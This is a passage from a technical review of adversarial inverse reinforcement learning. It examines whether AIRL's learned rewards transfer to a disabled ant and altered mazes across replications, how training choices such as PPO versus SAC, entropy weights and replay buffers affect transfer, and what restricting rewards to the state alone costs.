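None of the experiments above meets all these conditions, and none tests GAIL's frozen discriminator on the disabled ant. The mirrored C-maze comes closest, and AIRL wins there by a smaller margin than in the 2017 table, even with a gradient penalty. State-action AIRL does poorly on the ant, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the 189-point gap, but it is still unknown how much of that gap a frozen GAIL discriminator would close.

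## Do the transfer results hold up when others repeat them?

The transfer results hold up only in part. In the closest repetition, from 2018, AIRL's state-only reward again transferred better than its state-action reward and again earned about 41 percent of the ground-truth score on the disabled ant. Two groups that switched to SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience, could not reproduce the ant result. Several other papers that seem to confirm the 2017 scores either copy them or report a different test.

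### The 2018 re-run

Qureshi and colleagues ran AIRL as a baseline for their own method, with the same changes to the maze and the ant as in the 2017 experiments. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and trained the ground-truth policy with TRPO, the algorithm Fu and colleagues had used. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Reward used for retraining | Maze | Disabled ant |
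|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 |
| Ground truth | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.7 ± 14.4 |

The advantage of the state-only reward is unlikely to be due to chance. It is 129 points on the ant and 11 in the maze, and both differences are more than nine times their standard errors.

In the 2018 re-run, the state-only reward earned 40.6 percent of the ground-truth score on the ant, compared with 41.3 percent in 2017. The close match is partly luck, since the 2018 figure alone, from five runs, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 2017 table doesn't show whether AIRL's average came from five mediocre runs or a mixture of good runs and failures. In 2018 the standard deviation was 27, and it would have been over 100 if one of the five runs had failed completely. In this re-run, at least, the ant consistently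 learned to move forward with AIRL's reward, but not very well.

The state-action reward scored 46.1 in 2018, up from −41.4 in 2017, when the ant did not move forward at all. The two rewards ranked in the same order both times, but the state-action reward did not fail completely in 2018.

Qureshi and colleagues got a weaker maze result than the original. Their state-only reward fell 3.1 points short of the ground truth, about 12 standard errors, whereas Fu and colleagues' came within 0.37 points. But the re-run was also a harder test, because its reward was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, which, unlike the linear reward of 2017, could have learned to favor the old path. It still transferred much better than the state-action version. The 3.1-point gap may come from shaping that the network picked up, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

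The re-run also suggests that a reward can transfer moderately well even if AIRL imitates the expert badly. In a separate imitation test with 20 demonstrations, Qureshi and colleagues' state-only AIRL policy scored 271 on a healthy ant, or 29 percent of the expert's 935, compared with 71 percent in 2017. AIRL's theorems assume that the learner matches the expert by the end of training, so they cannot explain why a reward from such poor training worked as well as it did on the disabled ant.

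Qureshi and colleagues had little reason to tune a competitor's method, so their AIRL scores may be somewhat low. They also left GAIL and GAN-GCL out of the transfer tests, so they did not check GAIL's 2017 score of −58.8 on the disabled ant.

The mirrored-maze test in the 2018 paper on the variational discriminator bottleneck was a second repetition of the maze experiment. Without a gradient penalty, AIRL's scores varied much more in this test than in Qureshi and colleagues' runs.

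### Two attempts with SAC

Arnob repeated both tests in 2020 with ten seeds, but he changed so much that he was effectively testing a new algorithm. He replaced TRPO with SAC, trained the discriminator on stored experience, and added a gradient penalty and a learned reward for what happens after an episode ends. He also trained the policy on the state-only reward g alone, whereas the original method uses f − log π. He chose this version after comparing four options on the healthy ant with a single seed.

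The retraining also differed. Fu and colleagues started with a new policy in the target environment, while Arnob continued training the policy from the source environment. He notes that such a policy does not explore much.

In the maze, the agent reached the goal, but its performance varied widely between runs. Arnob found two ways to reduce this variation. The first was to build the policy from eight smaller policies and a "gating" network that sets the weight of each. This worked only if he retrained the smaller policies as well as the gating network. The second was to let another policy act for up to 100 steps before the learner took over, so that the learner started from a different place in each episode. He calls this policy an expert, but also describes it as the policy learned in the imitation task. If it was an expert trained on the target maze, the ground-truth reward indirectly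 helped the learner.

Both versions of the policy failed on the disabled ant. Arnob shows this with learning curves and gives no average score. He does not conclude that the task is impossible for his method, and suggests trying ants with other body proportions.

Arnob's results are almost the reverse of Qureshi and colleagues'. His method imitated the expert well on the healthy ant, but its reward then failed on the disabled one. How well AIRL imitates the expert in the source environment therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether its reward will transfer.

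It's hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the learned reward, because Arnob did not also continue training the same starting policy on the ground-truth reward. If that had failed as well, the problem would have been the starting policy, which had learned to run sideways on four good legs.

Ni and colleagues made the other attempt, also in 2020, as part of their work on f-IRL. They write in an appendix that they ran AIRL on the disabled ant but "couldn't match the performance" reported in 2017. They do not give their score. They had rewritten AIRL to use SAC for their other experiments, and probably used that version here too.

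This version also performed badly in their other experiments. On the standard healthy ant, AIRL averaged between −55 and −14 over three seeds, depending on the number of demonstrations, while the expert scored about 5,900. It also failed on two of the other three robots. On the half-cheetah it reached 19 percent of the expert's score, but when Ni and colleagues froze the reward it had learned and trained a new policy on it in the same environment, that policy reached −3 percent of the expert's score. They had tuned the learning rates and the amount of stored experience separately for each robot. They add that two other groups also found that AIRL performed poorly.

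The failed ant run is weak evidence against transfer, because a version of AIRL that cannot imitate a healthy ant has probably not learned a reward worth transferring. The run does show that AIRL is difficult to reproduce with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, even for researchers using the original environment code.

### Copied scores in the f-IRL table

The main table in the f-IRL paper doesn't show this failed run. Ni and colleagues printed AIRL's 2017 score of 130.3 instead of a new one.

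| Method | Score on the disabled ant | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transfer | −29.9 | 2017, but from the maze |
| AIRL | 130.3 | 2017 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 145.5 | New, retrained with SAC |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | New, retrained with SAC |
| Ground truth | 315.5 | Same as the 2017 score with TRPO |

According to the appendix, the GAIL and AIRL scores come from Fu and colleagues, so the −29.9 for GAIL is a copying mistake that makes GAIL look better than it was.

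The two new scores are still useful because they come from methods that learn a state-only reward in another way. f-IRL compares how often the expert and the current policy visit each state, raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often, improves the policy with SAC, and repeats. It has no shaping function like AIRL's h. Ni and colleagues rely on AIRL's Theorem 5.1 to argue that the resulting reward is disentangled, so their argument has the same gap when transitions are random.

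f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL both scored slightly higher than AIRL had in 2017. This supports the broader claim that a state-only reward can teach a disabled ant to move, although it says nothing about AIRL's own way of learning one.

In a second table, Ni and colleagues raise f-IRL's score to 232.5 and write that it beats the other methods by a large margin when it has more demonstrations. But this score comes from the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other numbers in the table are unchanged, so the table compares f-IRL's best run with AIRL's average from another study. It is also unclear how many demonstrations f-IRL had for its original score of 141.1, since the appendix gives 16 in one place and 32 in another. Ni and colleagues could not match the number of demonstrations Fu and colleagues used either, because Fu and colleagues do not report it for the transfer tests in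 the 2017 paper.

The 130.3 result appears in three papers, including the 2022 work on maximum-likelihood IRL, but it almost certainly comes from a single set of five runs. One of the later groups tried to repeat the result and failed, so it would be wrong to count the later papers as two successful replications.

### Tests that changed something else

In *oIRL*, Venuto and colleagues (2020) compare ordinary AIRL with their own method, which splits a task into smaller skills, each with its own reward. They tested both on two altered ants, one with a single shortened leg and the other with legs twice the normal length. AIRL scored 134.3 on the first, which looks like another confirmation of the transfer results but is 40 percent of the 335.4 that PPO reached with the ground-truth reward. On the second, AIRL scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for PPO.

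The 40 percent is a coincidence. Venuto and colleagues took the policy that AIRL had trained on the normal ant and ran it on the altered ants without further training. They call this "direct policy transfer", and Fu and colleagues had tested GAIL the same way. The scores measure how well an old gait works on a new body and don't test AIRL's reward. Shortening one leg is probably a milder change than disabling two, because the old gait can still work reasonably well with one short leg.

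Their mazes have the same limitation. AIRL's copied policy scored 0.64 when the gap in a barrier moved from the middle to the right, and 0.11 when a blockade moved in another maze. The ground-truth reward gave 1.00 in both mazes. On four harder tasks, in which the altered ants had to get through a maze or push a block aside, AIRL's policies reached 2 to 29 percent of the ground-truth score.

*OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) tested rewards in changed environments with a modified version of AIRL. The method trains AIRL's discriminator on stored experience. Like Arnob's method, it drops the entropy and shaping terms from the reward that trains the policy. It also adds a behavioral cloning term that pulls the policy toward the demonstrator's actions where they look better than the policy's own. The researchers trained the expert with SAC, ran every experiment with five seeds, and used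 AIRL and f-IRL as baselines. They report that OPIRL's reward transferred and that the other IRL methods did not perform as well. This suggests that reusing old experience does not always prevent transfer, despite Arnob's result on the ant.

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) moved further from AIRL in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with RHIRL, a method that has no discriminator. It plans a short distance ahead from each point in a run, compares the result with the matching piece of the demonstration, and adjusts a cost function to bring the two closer. The cost has a learned part that depends only on the state and a fixed penalty for large control signals, which a state-only AIRL reward lacks. The learned part remained useful when Xu and colleagues changed the amount of noise in the controls. Changing the noise alters the dynamics much less than disabling two legs does, so this finding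 does not help to settle whether AIRL's ant result is reliable.

### The scores side by side

The table below collects the AIRL scores for altered ants. The last column divides each score by the ground-truth score from the same study.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Runs | AIRL | Ground truth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, state only | Original | 5 | 130.3 | 315.5 (TRPO) | 41% |
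| Fu and colleagues, state and action | Original | 5 | −41.4 | 315.5 (TRPO) | −13% |
| Qureshi and colleagues, state only | Re-run | 5 | 175.5 | 432.7 (TRPO) | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues, state and action | Re-run | 5 | 46.1 | 432.7 (TRPO) | 11% |
| Arnob | Modified method | 10 | Failed, no average given | 1,089 (SAC) | – |
| Ni and colleagues, own run | Re-run, probably with SAC | Not given | Below 130.3, score not given | Not given | – |
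| Ni and colleagues, printed score | Copy | – | 130.3 | 315.5 (TRPO) | 41% |
| Venuto and colleagues, one short leg | Policy transfer | 100 | 134.3 | 335.4 (PPO) | 40% |
| Venuto and colleagues, long legs | Policy transfer | 100 | −11.6 | 142.9 (PPO) | −8% |

Four rows show a share of about 40 percent, but only two of them are separate measurements of how well AIRL's reward transfers.

The next table gives each maze score's difference from the ground truth, because all the scores are negative and percentages would be misleading. For example, Qureshi and colleagues' state-only reward would get 162 percent of the ground-truth score even though it did worse.

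| Study | AIRL | Ground truth | Points below the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, state only | −8.82 | −8.45 | 0.4 |
| Qureshi and colleagues, state only | −8.07 | −4.98 | 3.1 |
| Discriminator bottleneck study, plain AIRL | −15.3 | −5.1 | 10.2 |
| Discriminator bottleneck study, AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 | −5.1 | 4.0 |
| Arnob, modified method | Solved with high variance, no average given | −7.4 | – |

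Every group used an AIRL reward to get at least some agents to the goal in the changed maze, so the basic result seems sound. However, none of the later average scores came as close to the ground-truth score as the 2017 score did.

### The ground-truth score keeps moving

The ground-truth score depends on the algorithm and the study as well as the task. On the disabled ant, TRPO reached 315.5 in 2017 and 432.7 in 2018, while Arnob's SAC policies reached 1,089. AIRL's score as a fraction of the ground-truth score therefore depends heavily on which of these we use.

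| Score on the disabled ant | Share of 315.5 | Share of 432.7 | Share of 1,089 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL in 2017, 130.3 | 41% | 30% | 12% |
| AIRL in 2018, 175.5 | 56% | 41% | 16% |
| f-IRL, 141.1 | 45% | 33% | 13% |
| f-IRL, best seed, 232.5 | 74% | 54% | 21% |

The fair comparison for AIRL is with the ground-truth score from the same study and algorithm, and AIRL reaches 41 percent of that score both times. The 12 percent in the last column compares a TRPO policy with a SAC policy, so it reflects differences in the algorithm as well as the reward.

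The f-IRL result should also be compared with a ground-truth score from the same algorithm. Ni and colleagues retrained their policies with SAC but used a ground-truth score from TRPO. Arnob's SAC score is the closest available replacement, and using it lowers f-IRL's share of the ground-truth score from 45 to about 13 percent. This correction is rough because the two groups may have used different settings and amounts of training.

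A stronger algorithm could either raise or lower AIRL's share. Suppose a learned reward favors forward movement but omits the penalty for large control signals. SAC might find a much faster gait than TRPO did, which would raise the ground-truth score, or one that wastes a lot of effort, which would lower it. We therefore can't predict what SAC would get from the same reward by multiplying AIRL's 130.3 by the improvement in the ground-truth score. That takes an experiment, which Zhang and colleagues ran in 2024. They came close to SAC's ground-truth score with rewards learned using PPO but not with rewards learned using SAC.

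Changing the algorithm also affects the demonstrations. Arnob's SAC experts averaged 2,430 points on the healthy ant, while the TRPO expert in Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmark scored 1,538. The rewards in the two studies may therefore come from quite different gaits.

In the maze, TRPO scored −8.45 in 2017 and −4.98 in 2018, with SAC's −7.4 in between, so the choice of algorithm does not explain the differences. The expert in the discriminator bottleneck study scored −5.1, close to the 2018 figure. The groups may have used slightly different mazes or episode lengths. If they did not, the 2017 reference was well short of the best possible score, and AIRL's result in the 2017 study looked near-perfect partly because the reference was weak.

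### The question in 2026

The 2018 study remains the closest repetition of the ant test described here, and five runs are few for a result that later papers have quoted so often. The 2026 study of Arctic shipping retrained policies on AIRL's state-only reward, with good results, but kept the dynamics the same.

In other recent work, Villin and colleagues collect demonstrations under several dynamics. They first cycle through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then choose the ones that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and its rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. Repeating a test on one disabled ant cannot support such a general claim. The bound doesn't apply to AIRL, though, because AIRL learns from demonstrations in a single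 environment.

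## Which training choices decide whether the reward transfers?

The reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL has the clearest effect on transfer of any setting researchers have varied. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that rewards learned with PPO transferred well to changed mazes and altered ants, while rewards learned with SAC did not. Neither of the two explanations they have offered holds up. Other choices, such as the form of g or the weight on entropy, could also matter, but most studies that varied such choices measured only imitation.

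### The settings behind the 2017 results

In the maze and ant experiments, Fu and colleagues used a linear g and a two-layer network for h. A linear g cannot easily reward the old path through the maze, and it also extrapolates simply. If it rewards forward velocity, it does so at the same rate for a healthy ant that runs and a disabled ant that crawls, even though the demonstrations contain no crawling. If g were a neural network, it could fit the same demonstrations and give crawling almost any score.

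If g is a linear function of position, it can't peak in the middle of the floor, so it can't mark a goal there. If the true reward has such a peak, g can't equal it, and Theorem C.1 no longer applies. Even so, Qureshi and colleagues got a weaker maze result when they used a network for g, which is consistent with the linear form being helpful.

The samples from the last 20 rounds, which Fu and colleagues used to prevent forgetting, involve a similar trade-off. The discriminator's formula uses π(a|s), the current policy's probability, while most of these samples come from older policies. Let μ be the mixture of policies that produced the samples. Setting AIRL's formula equal to the best possible discriminator now gives

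f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] + log [p_E(s) / p_μ(s)].

The middle term is new. It is close to zero if the policy has barely changed over the last 20 rounds. Otherwise, it raises f for actions the learner takes more often now than it used to.

In the earlier example with states X and Y, suppose the learner already matches the expert, but half of the stored steps date from when it acted at random. The best-fitting g is then about 2 higher at Y than at X, twice the true difference. A longer memory therefore protects against forgetting but distorts the reward more. Fu and colleagues report results for only one length, so we don't know how much the length mattered.

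The reported entropy weights, 0.1 for the ant and 1.0 for the maze, are harder to interpret because AIRL's training signal, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. The total weights were 1.1 and 2.0 if TRPO added its own bonus on top, or 0.1 and 1.0 if that bonus replaced the −log π term. The appendix doesn't make clear which is right.

The total weight matters because the discriminator's formula assumes it is exactly 1. With any other weight, copying the expert is no longer the policy's best response to f = log π_E, so training can't settle there. The two-state example illustrates the size of the error. Suppose training with total weight β settles where the discriminator is optimal for the current policy and the policy is optimal for the resulting f. The log-odds that the learner chooses Y are then 1.71/(β + 0.9), and the learned reward difference is 1.9 minus that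 number.

| Total entropy weight | Learner's time in Y | Learned g(Y) − g(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 0.19 |
| 1.0 (as the theory assumes) | 71% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 70% | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 64% | 1.31 |

Too little entropy causes larger errors here than too much. Y still has the higher reward in every row, so an agent that maximizes g would go to the right place. In a task with competing goals, errors of this size could change which behavior earns the most reward.

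### Tuning when the true reward is hidden

Every score Fu and colleagues could have used to rank their grid search results has a drawback. The ground-truth score in the target environment would have used information that AIRL is not supposed to have. The ground-truth score in the source environment reveals less of that information, but still assumes that someone knows the true reward. They used different entropy weights for the ant and the maze, which suggests that they tuned each task separately.

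Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021) that most imitation research has this problem. If the true reward were available, researchers could train on it directly and would not need imitation. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, using behavioral cloning, an adversarial method similar to GAIL, and a third method that matches the expert's behavior without a discriminator. They then simulated practitioners who each try 25 combinations of settings and keep the one that scores best on a given measure.

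The best substitute for the true reward was a measure of how closely the states the agent visits match those in the demonstrations. On five standard walking and running tasks, policies selected with this measure were about as good as the demonstrator. The total learned reward worked poorly as a substitute, probably because an adversarial method's reward keeps changing during training and its scale depends on the settings. On four tasks with a robot hand, all three methods did much worse when practitioners used substitutes instead of the true reward. Published scores can therefore considerably overstate how well a method would work in real use.

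Settings that work well on one task can also fail on another. When Hussenot and colleagues tuned the adversarial method on the one-legged hopper and then used the same settings on the ant, the method got only 12 percent of the way from a random policy's score to the demonstrator's. With settings tuned on the ant, it reached 103 percent.

These were all tests of imitation, and tuning for transfer is harder. Comparing visited states requires demonstrations, and the target environment has none. In the source environment, the comparison would favor the settings that imitate best, but good imitation has not reliably led to good transfer. It would be cleaner to tune AIRL on one pair of environments with a known reward, then test the same settings on another pair. The scores might well be lower, but we would know from them what to expect when the true reward is unknown.

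### Learning the reward with PPO and using it with SAC

Zhang and colleagues learned a reward with either PPO or SAC in the source environment, then used either PPO or SAC to train a new policy on that reward in the target environment. They tried all four combinations on five transfers, three between mazes and two from the normal ant to altered ones, with five random seeds for each transfer.

Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked best overall. In all five transfers, this combination came close to SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly regardless of the retraining algorithm. Using PPO at both stages worked well when the maze's wall changed sides, but fell behind in the other four transfers.

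The last result suggests that the retraining algorithm matters too. If a reward learned with PPO can come close to the ground truth when SAC is used for retraining, some of AIRL's shortfall on the disabled ant in 2017 and 2018 may have been due to TRPO. We can't say how much, because Zhang and colleagues report learning curves rather than final scores. They also didn't train PPO on the ground-truth reward, so PPO might have struggled in those four transfers even with a perfect reward.

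They also checked that their results didn't depend on a lucky choice of when to stop training. They took rewards saved between 4 and 5 million steps in the maze and between 9 and 10 million on the ant, choosing five at random plus the last one in each case, and retrained on each reward with five seeds. All of the rewards transferred well. Changing the amount of expert data from 10,000 to 1,000,000 made little difference either.

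This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a lucky stopping point, but the saved rewards come from a short stretch at the end of training and probably resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues describe the seeds as "five seeds in the target environment", so they may have retrained on a single learned reward five times. That would test whether retraining is reliable, but not whether PPO reliably learns a good reward.

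It is also unclear which reward was transferred. The algorithm's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, instead of g alone. If π is the frozen source policy, this reward is zero everywhere once training has succeeded, so transfer could work only if training stopped short of the optimum. If π is the new policy, the reward is f plus an entropy bonus, which should transfer about as well as g. The results make the second reading more plausible.

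### Does SAC's entropy bonus end up in the reward?

In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to SAC's entropy bonus. They derive that a reward learned with SAC has the form

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)],

where f is a function of the state, as in the proof of Theorem 5.1, and α is SAC's entropy weight. The last term depends on the policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. They argue that PPO avoids this term because its objective has no entropy bonus. They also write that Fu and colleagues based Theorem 5.1 on the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action without such a bonus.

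But Fu and colleagues used the soft Bellman equation for both the true and the learned reward. The entropy bonus appears in both equations and cancels, so there is no extra term. Zhang and colleagues get the term because they assume the expert maximizes the true reward without an entropy bonus, while the learner maximizes the learned reward with one.

These assumptions can rarely be true together. Without an entropy bonus, an optimal policy uses only the best actions in each state, while SAC's optimal policy gives every action some probability. The theorem requires the two policies to be the same. With finitely many actions, this is possible only if all the actions in each state are equally good. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any task where the expert has to prefer some actions to others.

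PPO also has an entropy bonus in this setting, because both algorithms in Zhang and colleagues' experiments received f − log π as their reward, and the −log π term supplies the bonus.

### Importance weights that SAC does not use

The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues gives a different reason, the variance of importance sampling. A learner that reuses actions chosen by an older policy π_b can correct for the difference from its current policy π by weighting each sample by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). These weights average 1, but they vary more as the two policies diverge. Zhang and colleagues show that this adds variance to a Q-learning update, and conclude that SAC is too unstable for learning rewards. They set this added variance to zero for PPO because it uses fresh data.

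Standard SAC doesn't use these weights. Arnob writes out the update, which takes a stored step from s to s′ and adds its reward to the estimated value of a new action that the current policy chooses in s′. The stored action needs no correction, because Q(s,a) is the value of taking a in s, no matter which policy chose it. PPO does use a ratio of this kind, which it clips to keep each update small.

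When Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on four simulated robots, AIRL learned faster with SAC and came close to the expert's score. This suggests that SAC doesn't make training unstable, since we would expect instability to hurt imitation as well as transfer. However, they used several policy updates for each discriminator update in the SAC version, which may have helped.

They also tried TD3, an algorithm that reuses old data as SAC does but has no entropy bonus. Its imitation scores in the source maze varied widely over ten seeds, and they did not test transfer with it. Such a test could have helped separate the effect of the entropy bonus from that of reusing old data.

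### Counting entropy twice and learning from old data

A third possible explanation for why SAC's rewards failed is that the entropy bonus is counted twice, since f − log π already contains one and SAC adds its own. This is an error, but it is probably too small to explain the failure. With SAC's weight set to 0.2, as in Arnob's ant experiments, the total weight would be 1.2, which would raise the learned difference in reward in the two-state example from 1 to only 1.09. Fu and colleagues may have used a total weight of 2.0 in the maze, where their reward transferred almost perfectly.

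To compare four training signals, Arnob trained AIRL with SAC on a healthy ant, using 50 demonstrations and a single seed.

| Reward the policy trains on | g depends on | Entropy bonus in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| f − log π | state and action | yes |
| f − log π | state only | yes |
| g alone | state and action | no |
| g alone | state only | no |

The state-only g worked best by such a wide margin that he didn't repeat the test with more seeds or other environments. His text and list are inconsistent about which of the first two versions is state-only, but this doesn't change which version worked best.

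We would expect this if counting entropy twice were harmful, but switching from f − log π to g also removes the shaping term. Arnob did not test f alone, which would have separated the two changes. The comparison also measured only imitation. His later transfer test on the disabled ant used the version that had done better and still failed, so removing the second entropy bonus was not enough to make the reward transfer there.

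Old data may be a bigger problem. Arnob's discriminator draws the learner's samples from a buffer of stored experience, which has the same effect as making Fu and colleagues' 20-round window much longer. If the current policy almost never takes a stored action, π(a|s) is tiny and the discriminator classifies the action as the expert's unless f is extremely low. Training then has to change f to compensate for the difference between the old and new policies, and some of that change can end up in g. PPO would have less of this problem if its discriminator were trained only on recent samples.

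If Zhang and colleagues' SAC version used a similar buffer, the buffer could explain their results, but they did not test this. A test could keep SAC and train the discriminator only on fresh samples. OPIRL is some evidence against this explanation, since it also trains its discriminator on stored experience and Hoshino and colleagues report that its rewards transfer. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, OPIRL did worse than learning with PPO and retraining with SAC.

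### What imitation studies add

The largest study of these choices, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), measured imitation but not reward transfer. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, randomly varying dozens of settings. They found that including log π in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. Adding AIRL's shaping term made little difference. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced both features to recover transferable rewards.

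The result for log π fits the idea that old data causes trouble. Orsini and colleagues got the best imitation when the discriminator drew the learner's samples from as large a store as possible. A large store doesn't create the mismatch described above when the discriminator lacks log π. In AIRL, however, a large store could improve imitation while making the reward less accurate, so imitation and transfer can call for different choices.

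Several studies have looked at discriminators that separate the expert from the learner so easily that the policy gets little guidance on how to improve. Zhang and colleagues say AIRL is vulnerable to this kind of overfitting, citing work by Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) on video games.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, argue that the solution is to make the learned reward smooth, or Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They enforced this approximately with a gradient penalty. Without the penalty, GAIL with stored experience learned nothing with the computing power they had. They also proved that if the reward is not smooth, small variations can compound over time and make the estimated values change very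 sharply.

Orsini and colleagues partly disagree. They got excellent results on four of the easier robot tasks without explicitly smoothing the discriminator, and on the harder ones, common techniques such as dropout and weight decay often worked about as well as a gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues reply that these techniques also make a network smoother, though less directly. The two findings may be compatible. When Orsini and colleagues used no explicit smoothing, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate at least 100 times lower than the policy's, and they suspect that such slow learning has an effect similar to smoothing.

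The best evidence that smoothness helps transfer comes from the mirrored mazes in the 2018 paper on the discriminator bottleneck. A gradient penalty improved AIRL's reward in the simpler maze but not in the harder one. Fu and colleagues used a linear g, which is already as smooth as a reward can be for a given overall slope. This may be another reason it transferred well.

How the algorithm handles the end of an episode can also affect the reward. Many implementations treat everything after the end as worth zero, so an always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues' 2019 method, discriminator-actor-critic, adds an extra state that the agent enters when an episode ends and learns a reward for staying there. In Arnob's version of this, the final step is worth

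r(s,a) + γr_end / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a learned r_end of −0.1, ending an episode costs 9.9 points.

Orsini and colleagues found this correction crucial on tasks where episodes can end early. Without it, GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the others, which suggests that agents were learning mainly to survive. The correction could also help with transfer. The undetermined constant in g matters when episodes can end early, but if r_end includes the same constant, it affects short and long episodes equally. This works only if r_end is transferred along with g, which neither study tested.

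More recent work has tested whether learned rewards can train new agents, but without changing the dynamics. *Hybrid-AIRL*, presented in April 2026, adds a supervised loss that pulls the policy toward the expert's actions. It also adds random noise to keep the discriminator from overfitting, and can use the true reward, if available, to train the discriminator. The researchers froze the learned rewards and trained new agents on them in five standard environments, including the ant, and in two-player poker. In most of these tasks, the hybrid rewards led to higher scores or faster learning than ordinary AIRL's.

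The difference was largest in poker. Across a million tournaments against a standard agent, the agent trained on AIRL's reward lost an average of 0.693 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets), while the agent trained on the hybrid reward won an average of 0.096. The rules were the same in both stages, and the researchers state that their method does not recover disentangled rewards.

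## Must a portable reward depend on the state alone?

A portable reward has to depend on whatever the ground-truth reward depends on, which may include actions as well as the state. AIRL restricts the reward to a function of the state in order to choose among the many rewards that fit demonstrations from one environment. This works if the ground-truth reward depends only on the state. If it also penalizes effort, as rewards for walking robots usually do, a state-only reward can't match it. Researchers have tried to lift the restriction by constraining the shaping term or by observing the expert under several dynamics, but both approaches require something that AIRL does not.

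### What the restriction costs

Suppose an agent in state X can move to state Y with a gentle push or a forceful one, and the forceful push earns 1 point less. A soft-optimal expert picks the gentle push e ≈ 2.7 times as often, so it uses force on 27 percent of these moves. Under a state-only reward, the two pushes are equally good because they lead to the same state, so a learner would use force half the time. AIRL's shaping term can't distinguish the pushes either, since it depends only on the states before and after the action.

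Cao and colleagues study a continuous version with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. They prove that a state-only reward can explain an expert's policy only if the policy's average action depends on the state in one exact way. For example, suppose an expert pushes a cart along a line, and the cart's position changes by the force applied plus some noise. The expert's average action must always close the whole gap to its preferred position in one step. No state-only reward fits an expert that saves effort by closing half the gap at each step. If the penalty for effort is the square of the force, covering 10 units in one push incurs a penalty of 100, while repeatedly halving the gap incurs a total of about 33.

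Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the restriction in their imitation benchmark, where the environment does not change. Qureshi and colleagues ran a similar benchmark with 20 demonstrations instead of 50. Both groups report means over five runs.

| Task | Study | Expert | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Fu and colleagues | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |
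| Half-cheetah | Qureshi and colleagues | 2,139.8 | 1,826.3 | 121.1 |
| Ant | Fu and colleagues | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Ant | Qureshi and colleagues | 935.1 | 645.9 | 271.3 |
| Swimmer | Fu and colleagues | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Swimmer | Qureshi and colleagues | 76.2 | 49.5 | 33.2 |
| Pendulum | Fu and colleagues | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Pendulum | Qureshi and colleagues | −100.1 | −118.1 | −134.8 |

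The state-only version did worse than the state-action version in every row. In the 2017 benchmark, it scored 52 percent lower on the half-cheetah, 12 percent lower on the ant and 2 percent lower on the swimmer. Qureshi and colleagues found drops of 93, 58 and 33 percent on the same three tasks.

Fu and colleagues give 988.4 as the half-cheetah score of a random policy, which would mean state-only AIRL did worse than random. The number is probably missing a minus sign. Random actions barely move the robot but are still penalized for effort, and the random policies on the other three tasks scored below zero. If the true figure is −988.4, state-only AIRL's score was about two-thirds of the way from random to expert.

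Qureshi and colleagues attribute the score difference between the two versions of AIRL to the missing penalty on large joint forces. That explanation fits the examples above, but neither benchmark isolates the penalty's effect. A direct test would be to remove the penalty from the ground-truth reward, train a new expert, and check whether the two versions then score the same. Engineers who already know the penalty can add it to a state-only reward by hand, much as the receding-horizon method of 2022 adds a fixed penalty on control signals.

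### Tying the shaping term to empowerment

Qureshi and colleagues let the reward depend on the action and restricted the shaping term instead. In AIRL, the potential h can be any function that helps the discriminator. In their method, empowerment-regularized AIRL (EAIRL), the potential Φ has to approximate each state's empowerment, which measures how much the agent can influence what happens next:

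Φ(s) = max I(a; s′ | s).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the next state from knowing the action, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. On a grid where four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is log 4 ≈ 1.39. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent in place, so there are three outcomes and empowerment is log 3 ≈ 1.10. If all actions have the same effect, empowerment is zero.

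An exact calculation requires the dynamics, which are unknown. The method therefore trains an inverse model q(a|s,s′) to predict the action from the states before and after it, then adjusts Φ to shrink the gap between log q(a|s,s′) and log π(a|s) + Φ(s). The policy is trained to shrink the same gap and to fool the discriminator. According to the paper's derivation, this gives the policy a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment.

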